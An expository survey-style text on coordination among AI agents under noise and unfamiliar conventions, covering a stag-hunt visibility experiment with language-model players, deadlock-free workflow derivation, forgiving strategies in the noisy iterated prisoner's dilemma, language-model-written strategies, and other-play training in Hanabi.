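Before choosing, each player sends one word. The researchers varied who could see the words. In the broadcast condition, everyone saw every word. In the ring, each player saw only the words of its two neighbours. In the star, one player saw every word and the rest saw only that player's. Only some groups knew about the arrangement. The table shows how often all four players hunted the stag, over 20 games of five rounds in each condition.

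| Who sees the words | Players know the arrangement | Players do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all words (broadcast) | 70% | 100% |
| Each player sees two neighbours' words (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Most players see only the central player's word (star) | 0% | 80% |

Limited visibility did little harm unless the players knew about it. Players in the ring couldn't see one word out of three, but they cooperated in every round when they didn't know this. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that players who know someone's word is hidden start to wonder what it was, and whether the others are wondering too. The robots in the mail game reason similarly when they refuse to lift because they are waiting for a confirmation that may be missing.

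However, the two columns differ in more than what the players knew about visibility. The informed players' prompt included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The uninformed players' prompt had neither. They also didn't know how many players there were, and they never saw the past actions of anyone whose words were hidden from them. These differences seem to matter, because cooperation in the broadcast row was 30 points lower among informed players even though nothing was hidden. The effect in the ring and the star is much larger, so knowing about the restriction probably contributed, but the experiment can't show how much.

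The uninformed players did well because everyone else was in fact willing to hunt the stag. If the hidden player had announced a hare, the uninformed players would have hunted the stag just as confidently and got nothing. Their success is therefore not a reason to keep agents ignorant of gaps in their communication. It may be safer to tell agents about the gap and give them a reason not to worry about it, for example that all players run the same program and follow the same rule.

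### Guaranteeing the order of messages

Some failures come from the order in which messages are sent or received, rather than from what they mean. Two agents may each wait for the other to speak first, or an agent may receive a result before the warning that should have come with it. Engineers can rule out these failures in advance. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) does this with message sequence charts, a notation that telecommunications engineers use to specify protocols. Each agent is a vertical line, and each message is an arrow from one line to another. The paper's system, ZipperGen, adds choices and loops to these charts. The designer describes the whole workflow once, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent.

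In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a reviewer should look at it. An executor carries out the plan, and an orchestrator writes the final summary using the result and any review. The executor may finish before the reviewer. If the orchestrator took messages in the order they arrived, it could read the result first and get stuck, because its program expects the review. It also can't tell from silence whether a review is on its way or the planner skipped it.

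ZipperGen solves this by giving every choice in the workflow one owner. The owner makes the decision and automatically sends a control message to every agent whose next steps may depend on that decision. Here the planner tells the orchestrator whether to expect a review. Such messages are sometimes unavoidable. For example, if one agent tosses a coin to decide whether to continue a loop, and another has to perform one step per round, the second agent can't know when to stop unless the first tells it.

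Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs are free of deadlock, meaning every partial run can continue to a proper end. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The guarantee also holds when a language model writes the workflow while the system is running, as long as the workflow is valid in the notation. Writing a valid workflow is much easier for the model than writing several programs that never block one another. A designer can also require a person's approval before some action, and the derived programs will preserve that order.

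The proof assumes that every message arrives and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. If a control message were lost, the agent expecting it could wait forever, so an unreliable network needs an underlying layer that resends lost messages. The proof also treats the output of a language model, tool or person as a black box. It covers who sends what kind of data to whom and when, but not whether the content is true or whether the receiver understands it as the sender meant it. A planner that passed on the wrong Springfield would pass every check, because it would be sending valid text to the right agent at the right time.

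## Responding when a partner appears to have defected

A partner that does the wrong thing has made a mistake if the agents share one reward, but it may have acted on purpose if their interests partly conflict. The other agent then has to decide whether to retaliate, and it may have misread the partner's action as a betrayal.

The standard model of this situation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose robots from two firms unload at the same dock every day. Each can clear away its packaging before it leaves (cooperate) or drive off at once and save time (defect).

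| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the robot, 5 for the partner |
| Robot defects | 5 for the robot, 0 for the partner | 1 each |

On any single day, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, yet both robots earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, because each can respond tomorrow to what the other does today. The best-known way to respond is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first day and then copies what the partner did the day before. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs made no mistakes.

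### How one error becomes a feud

Suppose both robots play tit-for-tat and robot A makes an implementation error in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | A meant to cooperate but slipped |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | The same |
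| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | The same |

They now take turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Only another error can end the feud. If the robot that is due to defect slips and cooperates, both cooperate again. If the robot that is due to cooperate slips and defects, both defect in every round until yet another slip, which restarts the feud. The two kinds of slip are equally likely, so in the long run the robots spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it feuding and a quarter of it both defecting. Each averages

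¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 at any error rate above zero, the same as two players who choose by tossing coins. A lower error rate only delays the decline to this level. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round t with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. At a 5% error rate, this falls to about 74% by round 7. At 1%, it takes 34 rounds to fall to 75%, so tit-for-tat may be good enough for short encounters with reliable machines.

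A perception error has the same effect. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection, B defects in the next round and the feud begins.

Harsher strategies do worse. Grim Trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) recalls that it came 52nd of 62 entries in the second tournament, and last among the 39 entries that never defected first. Other programs sometimes defected once to test their partner's response, and Grim Trigger then defected for the rest of the game. Axelrod points out that mistakenly believing the partner has defected, even once, has the same effect.

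### Forgiving some defections at random

One obvious remedy is tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, so a single slip does no lasting damage. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers punishment. That partner averages a payoff of 4 per round, while the tolerant player averages 1.5.

Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving at random, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability g, so the partner can't predict which defections will go unpunished.

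If g is too high, though, defecting pays. Suppose a partner that normally cooperates defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 in that round. In the next round, the generous player punishes with probability 1 − g, and the partner gets 0 instead of 3, for an expected loss of 3(1 − g). The defection doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g ≤ 1/3.

A partner that always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g, which is less than 3 when g is below 1/2. The stricter limit of 1/3 therefore applies. This limit holds if the partner cares about future rounds as much as the present one.

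Now suppose that two generous players with g = 1/3 each make implementation errors 5% of the time, and let x be the long-run probability that a player cooperates. A player intends to cooperate if its partner has just cooperated, or if the partner defected and the player forgives it. It carries out that intention 95% of the time, and it cooperates by accident 5% of the time when it intends to defect. So

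x = 0.05 + 0.9 × (x + (1 − x)/3),

which gives x = 0.875. With g = 0 the same calculation gives 0.5, so generosity raises cooperation from 50% to 87.5%. It raises the average payoff from 2.25 to 2.86. If errors became rarer, cooperation between generous players would approach 100%, whereas for tit-for-tat it would stay at 50%.

Errors also weaken the threat of punishment, because the generous player sometimes fails to punish. At a 5% error rate, a selfish partner starts to gain from defecting when g, the probability of forgiving a defection, is above about 0.29. Designers who expect selfish partners should keep g below that value. Two generous players with g at 0.29 still cooperate 86% of the time.

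*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (2012)* proves a more general result about plans that depend only on the previous round. A plan is generous if it has some chance of cooperating after any defection by the partner. If two players use generous plans of a kind that can sustain cooperation, they always end up cooperating, whatever state they start in. Tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger lack this property.

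### Making amends

Random forgiveness is slow, since a generous player with g = 1/3 still punishes two defections in three. A player that knows it has slipped can do better by accepting the punishment. This is the idea behind contrite tit-for-tat. Gevers, in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, describes it as having three states:

- A content player cooperates. If its partner alone defects, it becomes provoked. If it alone defects, it becomes contrite.
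- A provoked player defects until its partner cooperates, and then becomes content.
- A contrite player cooperates, whatever its partner does, and becomes content once it has succeeded in cooperating.

Suppose A defects by mistake. A becomes contrite and B becomes provoked. In the next round, A cooperates and B defects, after which both are content and cooperate again instead of continuing to retaliate. Each earns 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6.

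Contrite tit-for-tat can repair an error only if both players agree about who was at fault. If A cooperates but B sees a defection, B becomes provoked and defects. A knows of no offence, so it takes B's punishment for an unprovoked attack and becomes provoked too. If all the errors are perception errors, a content player never defects by accident, so nobody becomes contrite and the strategy behaves exactly like tit-for-tat. The same thing happens if a player defects by accident without noticing.

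Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, works without the players agreeing on who was at fault. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If players A and B both use it and A defects by mistake, A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. After a perception error, recovery takes one round longer. But win-stay, lose-shift is easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, it alternates between defecting and cooperating and averages 0.5, while the partner averages 3, the same as the partner would have earned by cooperating.

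The table shows each strategy's long-run rate of cooperation and average payoff when both players use it. These figures apply if players notice their own slips and, for perception errors, don't see their payoffs, which would reveal their partner's actual move. The last two columns describe play without errors against a partner that always defects.

| Strategy | 5% implementation errors | 5% perception errors | Its payoff against a constant defector | The defector's payoff |
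|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50%, 2.25 | 50%, 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 87.5%, 2.86 | 91.7%, 2.91 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 90.9%, 2.90 | 50%, 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86.5%, 2.78 | 86.5%, 2.78 | 0.5 | 3 |

Contrite tit-for-tat is the best of the four strategies when agents sometimes take the wrong action by mistake but observe actions accurately. When their sensors are unreliable, it is no better than tit-for-tat, and a generous strategy is safer.

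In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested these remedies against a varied field of strategies, using tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies became more common. According to Axelrod's notes, *TourExec-Doc* (1996), the tournament program runs all 63 rules from the second tournament with an adjustable amount of noise. Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

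The difference between the first two results makes sense because a contrite player makes amends only for its own mistakes. If its partner plays ordinary tit-for-tat and defects by mistake, the contrite player punishes the defection, and the two enter a cycle of retaliation. A generous player can end such a cycle no matter whose mistake started it. At a 5% error rate, a generous player and a tit-for-tat player cooperate about 81% of the time, even though only the generous player forgives.

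### Waiting to see whether it was an accident

The strategies described so far respond to each defection by a fixed rule. An agent could instead learn how its partner usually behaves and use this to judge whether a defection was deliberate. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that does this. A story from the First World War inspired the work. A salvo from the German side interrupted an informal truce, and a German soldier called out an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British could believe him because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

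The program works in the following steps:

1. It sorts rounds by what both players did in the round before, which gives four situations.
2. If the partner has responded to a situation in the same way several times in a row, the program adopts this as a firm rule, for example "after we both cooperate, my partner cooperates".
3. If the partner breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule for the time being and starts to count violations. It continues to choose its moves as if the rule still held.
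4. If the partner follows the rule the next time it applies, the program puts the violation down to noise and resets the count to zero.
5. If the count passes a threshold, the program concludes that its partner's behaviour has changed, and begins to learn new rules.

The agent chooses each move by looking several rounds ahead and predicting the partner's responses from the rules it has learned about the partner's behavior. When it has no firm rule for a situation, it estimates how often the partner cooperates, giving more weight to recent rounds.

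The threshold has to be high enough that a run of random errors is unlikely to reach it. Au and Nau calculate that a 200-round match with a 10% error rate has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds at some point, a 16% chance of three in a row, and a 1.8% chance of four. Their most successful version used a threshold of four.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, the usual payoffs and a 10% error rate. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The first- and second-place programs each belonged to a team whose other programs were designed to give it points. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if the rules had limited teams to ten programs.

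The program loses a few points whenever a partner really does start defecting, because it keeps cooperating while it counts the defections. Au and Nau consider this worthwhile because, in their experience, cooperation is hard to restore once both players have begun to defect. The method works best with partners that behave predictably, and less well with a partner that forgives at random, since no firm rule describes when that partner will punish. A partner that knew the threshold could presumably also exploit the program by defecting until just short of it, then cooperating once to reset the count.

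### What people do

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle such errors. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money with a series of anonymous partners. After each round, a match continued with probability 7/8, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the move their partner ended up making, not the one the partner had chosen.

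Cooperating always took 2 points from the player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. The partner's gain was therefore 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the player's loss. Mutual cooperation earned each player between 1 and 6 points, and mutual defection earned nothing. At the highest ratio, the researchers also ran some sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and others with no errors.

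The experiment measured two kinds of tolerance. Leniency is continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is returning to cooperation after punishing the partner. The table gives results for the last four matches in each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Moves that were cooperative | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
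| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper gives both figures for leniency at the lowest ratio.)

Players were much more lenient when they knew that errors could happen. Many explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time the partner appeared to defect. An error rate of 1/16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, although it would have led two strict tit-for-tat players into repeated retaliation. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell by 23 percentage points. Players were also somewhat less lenient at this higher rate, which surprised the researchers.

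Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each person's moves. At the highest ratio and an error rate of 1/16, 82% of players seemed to use lenient strategies, which wait for two or three bad rounds in a row before punishing. Only 4% seemed to play tit-for-tat. The researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in any session with an error rate of 1/8, even at the highest ratio, where it is an equilibrium. They had suspected people would find it strange to resume cooperating because both players had just defected.

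*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) describes another experiment, which found that noise reduced people's cooperation with a partner that followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could counteract this. An agent that works with people should therefore expect them to overlook a first offence, and may lose their cooperation if it doesn't overlook theirs.

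### What forgiveness costs

Tolerance is worthwhile only if enough partners respond to it. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated the average points per match each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people used at an error rate of 1/8.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Best strategy that people used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.53 | Always defect |
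| 2 | 8.53 | 8.71 | 8.69 | Defect forever after two bad rounds in a row (9.03) |
| 2.5 | 11.33 | 14.64 | 14.65 | Punish twice after two defections in a row (14.72) |
| 4 | 21.04 | 29.01 | 29.67 | Tit-for-two-tats |

At the lowest ratio, 29% of players always defected and tolerance lost money. At every higher ratio, the most successful strategy was lenient, even though 14% to 23% of players always defected.

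However, some exploitative strategies would have done slightly better. The best of them would have defected in the first round and been lenient from then on. The best cooperative strategy earned 5.3% less than the best exploitative one at a ratio of 2, and 0.2% less at a ratio of 4. Nobody seemed to use these exploitative strategies. Tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any session, because a player could exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Its success depended on a population that had not learned to do this, so it is less dependable for software agents whose opponents can read their code or test them thousands of times.

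Leniency can be stable if the eventual punishment is severe enough. At the highest ratio, the strategy of defecting forever after two bad rounds in a row is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%. It is not an equilibrium without errors, because a player could then defect once without penalty. When errors are possible, a deliberate defection is risky because an error in the next round would end cooperation for good.

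Tit-for-tat also did nearly as well as the lenient strategies at the higher ratios. When one partner is tolerant, both escape feuds, so the stricter partner benefits without risk. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and 5% implementation errors, a tit-for-tat player that meets a generous one with g = 1/3 averages 2.86, the same to two decimal places as if it were generous itself. Agents that adapt to their own payoffs therefore have little incentive to become generous, even though they would all do worse if none were generous.

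When a designer chooses one rule for a whole fleet, replacing tit-for-tat with generous tit-for-tat gains each agent 0.61 points per round against another member of the fleet and loses it 0.30 against a constant defector. If those are the only kinds of partner and matches are long, the change raises the agents' average score once about a third of their encounters are within the fleet.

Contrition avoids this trade-off, because a contrite player never responds to an unprovoked defection by cooperating. Gevers simulated agents that moved around a grid and could die if they ran out of energy, with error rates up to 10%. Harsher conditions favoured more generosity, but contrite strategies did best when there were many errors or many potential defectors.

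### When the players keep different records

Fudenberg and colleagues' participants made mistakes, but both partners saw the same moves. Game theorists call this public monitoring, where all players observe the same signal, which depends on their actions but may not reveal them exactly. Under private monitoring, each player receives its own signal and doesn't see anyone else's.

Au and Nau give an example in which two players' records differ even though each correctly observes the other's move. Player 1 tries to cooperate and Player 2 defects, but noise turns Player 1's move into a defection. Player 1 doesn't notice, so it records that it cooperated and Player 2 defected, while Player 2 records that both defected.

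Punishment is hard to coordinate when players have different records of what happened. Suppose two players, A and B, agree that after any defection, both will defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. If they share a record, even an inaccurate one, they start and stop punishing together, and an error leads to only two rounds of mutual defection. Suppose instead that each relies on its own sensor, and B misreads A's cooperation in round 1 as a defection.

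| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates, having seen nothing wrong | Defects, as punishment |
| 3 | Defects, to punish B for round 2 | Defects, as punishment |
| 4 | Defects, as punishment | Cooperates, having finished |
| 5 | Cooperates, having finished | Defects, to punish A for round 4 |

Round 5 is the same as round 2, so the pattern repeats without any further error. Each player averages 2, which is worse than in the feud between tit-for-tat players. Neither has broken the agreement, but each punishes what looks like a new offence because it doesn't know the other is carrying out a punishment.

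Private signals also weaken the motive to punish. If B is confident that A follows the agreement but unexpectedly sees A defect, the most likely explanation is an error in B's own sensor. A probably noticed nothing and is about to cooperate, so punishing A would provoke needless retaliation, and B does better to ignore the signal. But if B always ignores such signals, A can defect without penalty, and the threat of punishment no longer sustains cooperation. A similar problem arises in the electronic mail game, where a robot would not act on information that its partner might lack. A public signal solves the problem because both players know that punishment is due.

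A player can avoid this problem by punishing in a way that doesn't require the other player's agreement. At Fudenberg and colleagues' highest benefit-to-cost ratio, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points and its partner gains 8. If A plays generous tit-for-tat with g = 3/4, each defection saves B 2 points now and loses it an average of 8 × ¼ = 2 points in the next round. B earns the same whatever it does, so it doesn't need to work out what A saw, and it loses nothing by following the same rule. If both players follow the rule, neither can gain by changing. With perception errors, g must be slightly lower. However, neither player has a positive reason to follow the rule either.

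Herrera and Kydd, in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, consider conflicts in which each side believes the other started it. In such a conflict, a strategy that waits for the guilty party to apologise by cooperating will wait forever. They argue that players must be willing to restore cooperation even when convinced that the other side is to blame and has not made amends. Generous tit-for-tat meets this condition, but contrite tit-for-tat does not.

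Designers may be able to remove the problem by giving the agents a shared log of their actions. The log doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly records that A defected, A can see the entry and make amends as if it were true, so contrite tit-for-tat works again. But both agents must be able to read the log reliably, and each must know that the other can.

### Strategies from language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, but this doesn't ensure that they handle noise well. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in plain English, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into Python programs. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt. The first only described the game.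 The second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third first presented a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and asked for a general approach before describing the game.

The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, once without noise and once with a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. The table shows what the cooperative strategies earned per round against one another, first without noise and then with it.

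| Prompt | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the game | 3.00 / 2.62 | 2.99 / 2.07 |
| With self-criticism | 2.99 / 2.61 | 2.86 / 2.05 |
| Realistic situation first | 2.82 / 2.74 | 2.64 / 2.51 |

At this error rate, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 and two generous ones with g = 1/3 would average 2.74, so ChatGPT-4o's strategies were fairly tolerant of noise. Claude's first two sets did worse than tit-for-tat, even though they had cooperated almost perfectly without noise. A test without errors would not have shown the difference. Willis and colleagues suggest that the realistic situations helped Claude allow for accidents.

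They also simulated populations of 12 agents, starting with equal numbers of each type, in which more successful agents gradually replaced less successful ones. When the prompt only described the game, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs without noise and 15% with it. With self-criticism, the figures were 16% and 37%. With noise, the aggressive strategies still earned no more than the others against any type of opponent, but the gap was narrower, so chance had more influence on which type survived. A type with no advantage would take over in a third of runs, and with 100 runs per condition, 37% is not clearly different from that. Willis and colleagues propose that noise hides restrained aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

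Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models choose each move themselves and explain their reasons. Small models from OpenAI and Google competed with ten classic strategies in seven tournaments, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the last one. The models made almost 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where this badly hurt their results. Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to restore cooperation after a defection by either side, and it still outscored OpenAI's model.

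These tournaments did not reverse any moves. They included a player that chose at random, which tests how a model treats an erratic partner but not whether it can tell a reliable partner's slip from a betrayal. The forgiveness that Payne and Alloui-Cros observed might help with noise, but their results can't establish this.

An agent also has to notice when a partner really has changed. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested this by replacing one classic strategy with another mid-game. The language models recognised the switch and adapted to it, but more slowly than people did. Adapting slowly, as Au and Nau's program does on purpose, protects an agent from overreacting to an accident, but it also gives a partner that has turned hostile more time to take advantage. A designer could have a separate program count violations and decide that the partner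 has changed once the count passes a threshold based on the measured error rate.

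## Preparing agents for partners with unfamiliar conventions

An agent must know a partner's normal behaviour to distinguish it from a mistake. It has no record of how a stranger behaves, so it interprets the stranger's first signal using conventions it learned elsewhere. Designers can train agents to avoid conventions that a stranger would have no reason to share, or build agents that work out a stranger's conventions during play.

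### How self-play produces private codes

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in Hanabi, the card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Convention Gap* (2026) sets out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, one 5 and two of every other rank. In the two-player game each player holds five cards, and together they try to build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They share eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

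- Play a card. It scores a point if it is the next card in its colour's stack. Otherwise the team loses a life.
- Discard a card, which regains a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to name a colour or a rank and point out every card in the partner's hand that matches it.

The highest possible score is 25. Under the strict rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

Hints are scarce, so players gain by giving them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a code in which "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Agents can arrive at such a code by accident, because they act almost at random early in self-play. Suppose one agent hints "blue" a few times when its partner's leftmost card is playable, and the partner plays it. The reward makes both more likely to do the same again, and each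 agent's habit makes the other's more useful. In another training run, the same process may start with "green" and the rightmost card.

Hu and colleagues examined agents from separate runs and found one that named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The partner could not detect the mismatch from the hint itself. It infers what it is holding from when its training partner would have given that hint. If its training partner would have done so only when the second card was playable, it is certain that the card is safe. Agents trained by one of the strongest self-play methods of the time averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

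### Success without shared meanings

Two agents that never fail at a task may still mean different things by their signals. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) puts pairs of simulated agents in separate rooms. In each round, one agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The other receives it and opens or closes a switch. Both then get the same reward, 1 if the action suits the light and −1 if it doesn't. Neither sees what the other saw or did, and neither knows in advance which action suits which light. Either agent may be the sender in a given round.

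The agents invent signals as they need them. For each signal, an agent adds up the rewards it has earned, keeping a separate total for each light when it was the sender and for each action when it was the receiver. It then favours the choices with the highest totals.

After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned an average reward of 1.00. The researchers counted the sender's intent as met if the receiver took the action that the sender would have taken if it had received its own signal. This happened only 49% of the time. In about 40% of the 1,000 repetitions the intent was almost always met, and in about another 40% it almost never was.

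Two agents can coordinate successfully even when they use the same message to mean different things. Suppose agent A sends "ba" when the light is red, while agent B sends it when the light is green. If each has learned what the other means by "ba", A responds to it as if the light were green, B responds as if it were red, and every round succeeds.

A third agent would hear "ba" from A when the light is red and from B when it is green. These agents don't keep separate records for different partners, so the third agent can't respond correctly to both. The table shows what happened when the researchers let agents meet new partners for another 10,000 rounds.

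| Group at first | Reward | Intent met | What changed | Reward afterwards | Intent met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joined | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all meeting one another | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joined | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, two of which never met | 0.99 | 50% | Those two began to meet | 0.71 | 69% |

Because a failure earns −1, an average reward of 0.80 means that 90% of rounds succeeded. Pairs that had started with shared meanings recovered fully after the third agent joined, but many that had started with opposite meanings did little better than chance.

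Kondylidis and colleagues infer that shared meanings require a group of at least three agents in which every agent can interact with every other. In the third row, the two agents that never met could both send "ba" for red while the agent between them sent it for green. This is impossible if all three meet, because any agent that hears "ba" from two others needs both to mean the same thing by it. By the same reasoning, five agents in a ring, each meeting only its two neighbours, would also have to agree, so having every pair interact is enough but not strictly necessary. For larger populations, the researchers suggest a core of three agents that all interact. Any agent that then communicates successfully with one of the three probably shares their meanings.

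The setting is very simple, with two lights, two actions and agents that only keep running totals. The conditions also held with three lights and three actions, and with unequal rewards. But the agents stopped exploring after the first 5,000 rounds, and their old totals still counted when the newcomer arrived. Agents that kept exploring, or kept a separate record for each partner, might have repaired the mismatch.

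Training agents in groups of three or more is an easy precaution, but it ensures agreement only within the group. Another group may give the same signals opposite meanings.

### Other-play

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages agents from adopting a convention when another would work equally well. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both pull the same lever. The players cannot talk, and the levers have no labels.

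Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so they earn 1 every time. An agent from another run has probably settled on a different lever. Agents from different runs match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. If both had pulled the lever that pays 0.9, they would have earned 0.9 every time, because a stranger can identify the only lever with that payoff.

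Other-play finds this answer by using the symmetries of the task. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Other-play looks for the pair that maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry chosen at random and E is the average over all of them. A policy that pulls one of the nine levers now meets a partner whose lever has been shuffled among the nine, and earns 1/9. No symmetry moves the tenth lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9.

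The method needs only a small change to ordinary training:

1. The designer lists the symmetries of the task.
2. At the start of each training episode, the program picks a random symmetry for each agent.
3. Each agent observes and acts through its own relabelling, so the two agents have different names for the same things.
4. The agents learn from the reward as usual.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). If the colours are shuffled between agents, one agent's "blue" hint may appear to its partner as "green" or any other colour, so "blue" can't come to mean "play your leftmost card". Ranks are not interchangeable, because players must play the 1s before the 2s, so agents can still build conventions on rank hints. They can also still learn some secret codes that don't depend on which colour is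 hinted. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

Other-play raised agents' average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Training self-play agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable raised the score to 17.65 without other-play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. In this test, teams kept their points when they ran out of lives. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

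Other-play requires the designer to know the task's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns approximate symmetries instead. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for symmetries by training a series of agents, each learning to play with the one before it. Training the whole series at the same time gave competitive results. Other-play also assumes that partners face the same task under different labels. Anwar and colleagues drop this assumption in their noisy version of the method.

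### When several strategies are equally good

Removing symmetric conventions can leave more than one strategy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* formalizes the problem as label-free coordination. Several designers receive copies of the same task with the labels shuffled. They can agree on a learning algorithm but not on the names of states, actions or observations. The best algorithm is the one whose separately trained agents get the highest reward together.

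Other-play can fail this test in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, so the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

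Repeating and switching work equally well if both partners follow the same rule. With either rule, the pair averages 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Other-play therefore does not favor either one, and separate training runs produced both. When a repeater is paired with a switcher, they fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first, and their second-round average is −0.5.

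Treutlein and colleagues prove that a tie-breaking rule solves the problem. Each designer trains several agents with other-play, scores them with a function that all designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function can be a neural network with random weights, as long as every designer uses the same weights. In experiments on two small games, agents chosen this way came close to the best possible result with unfamiliar partners.

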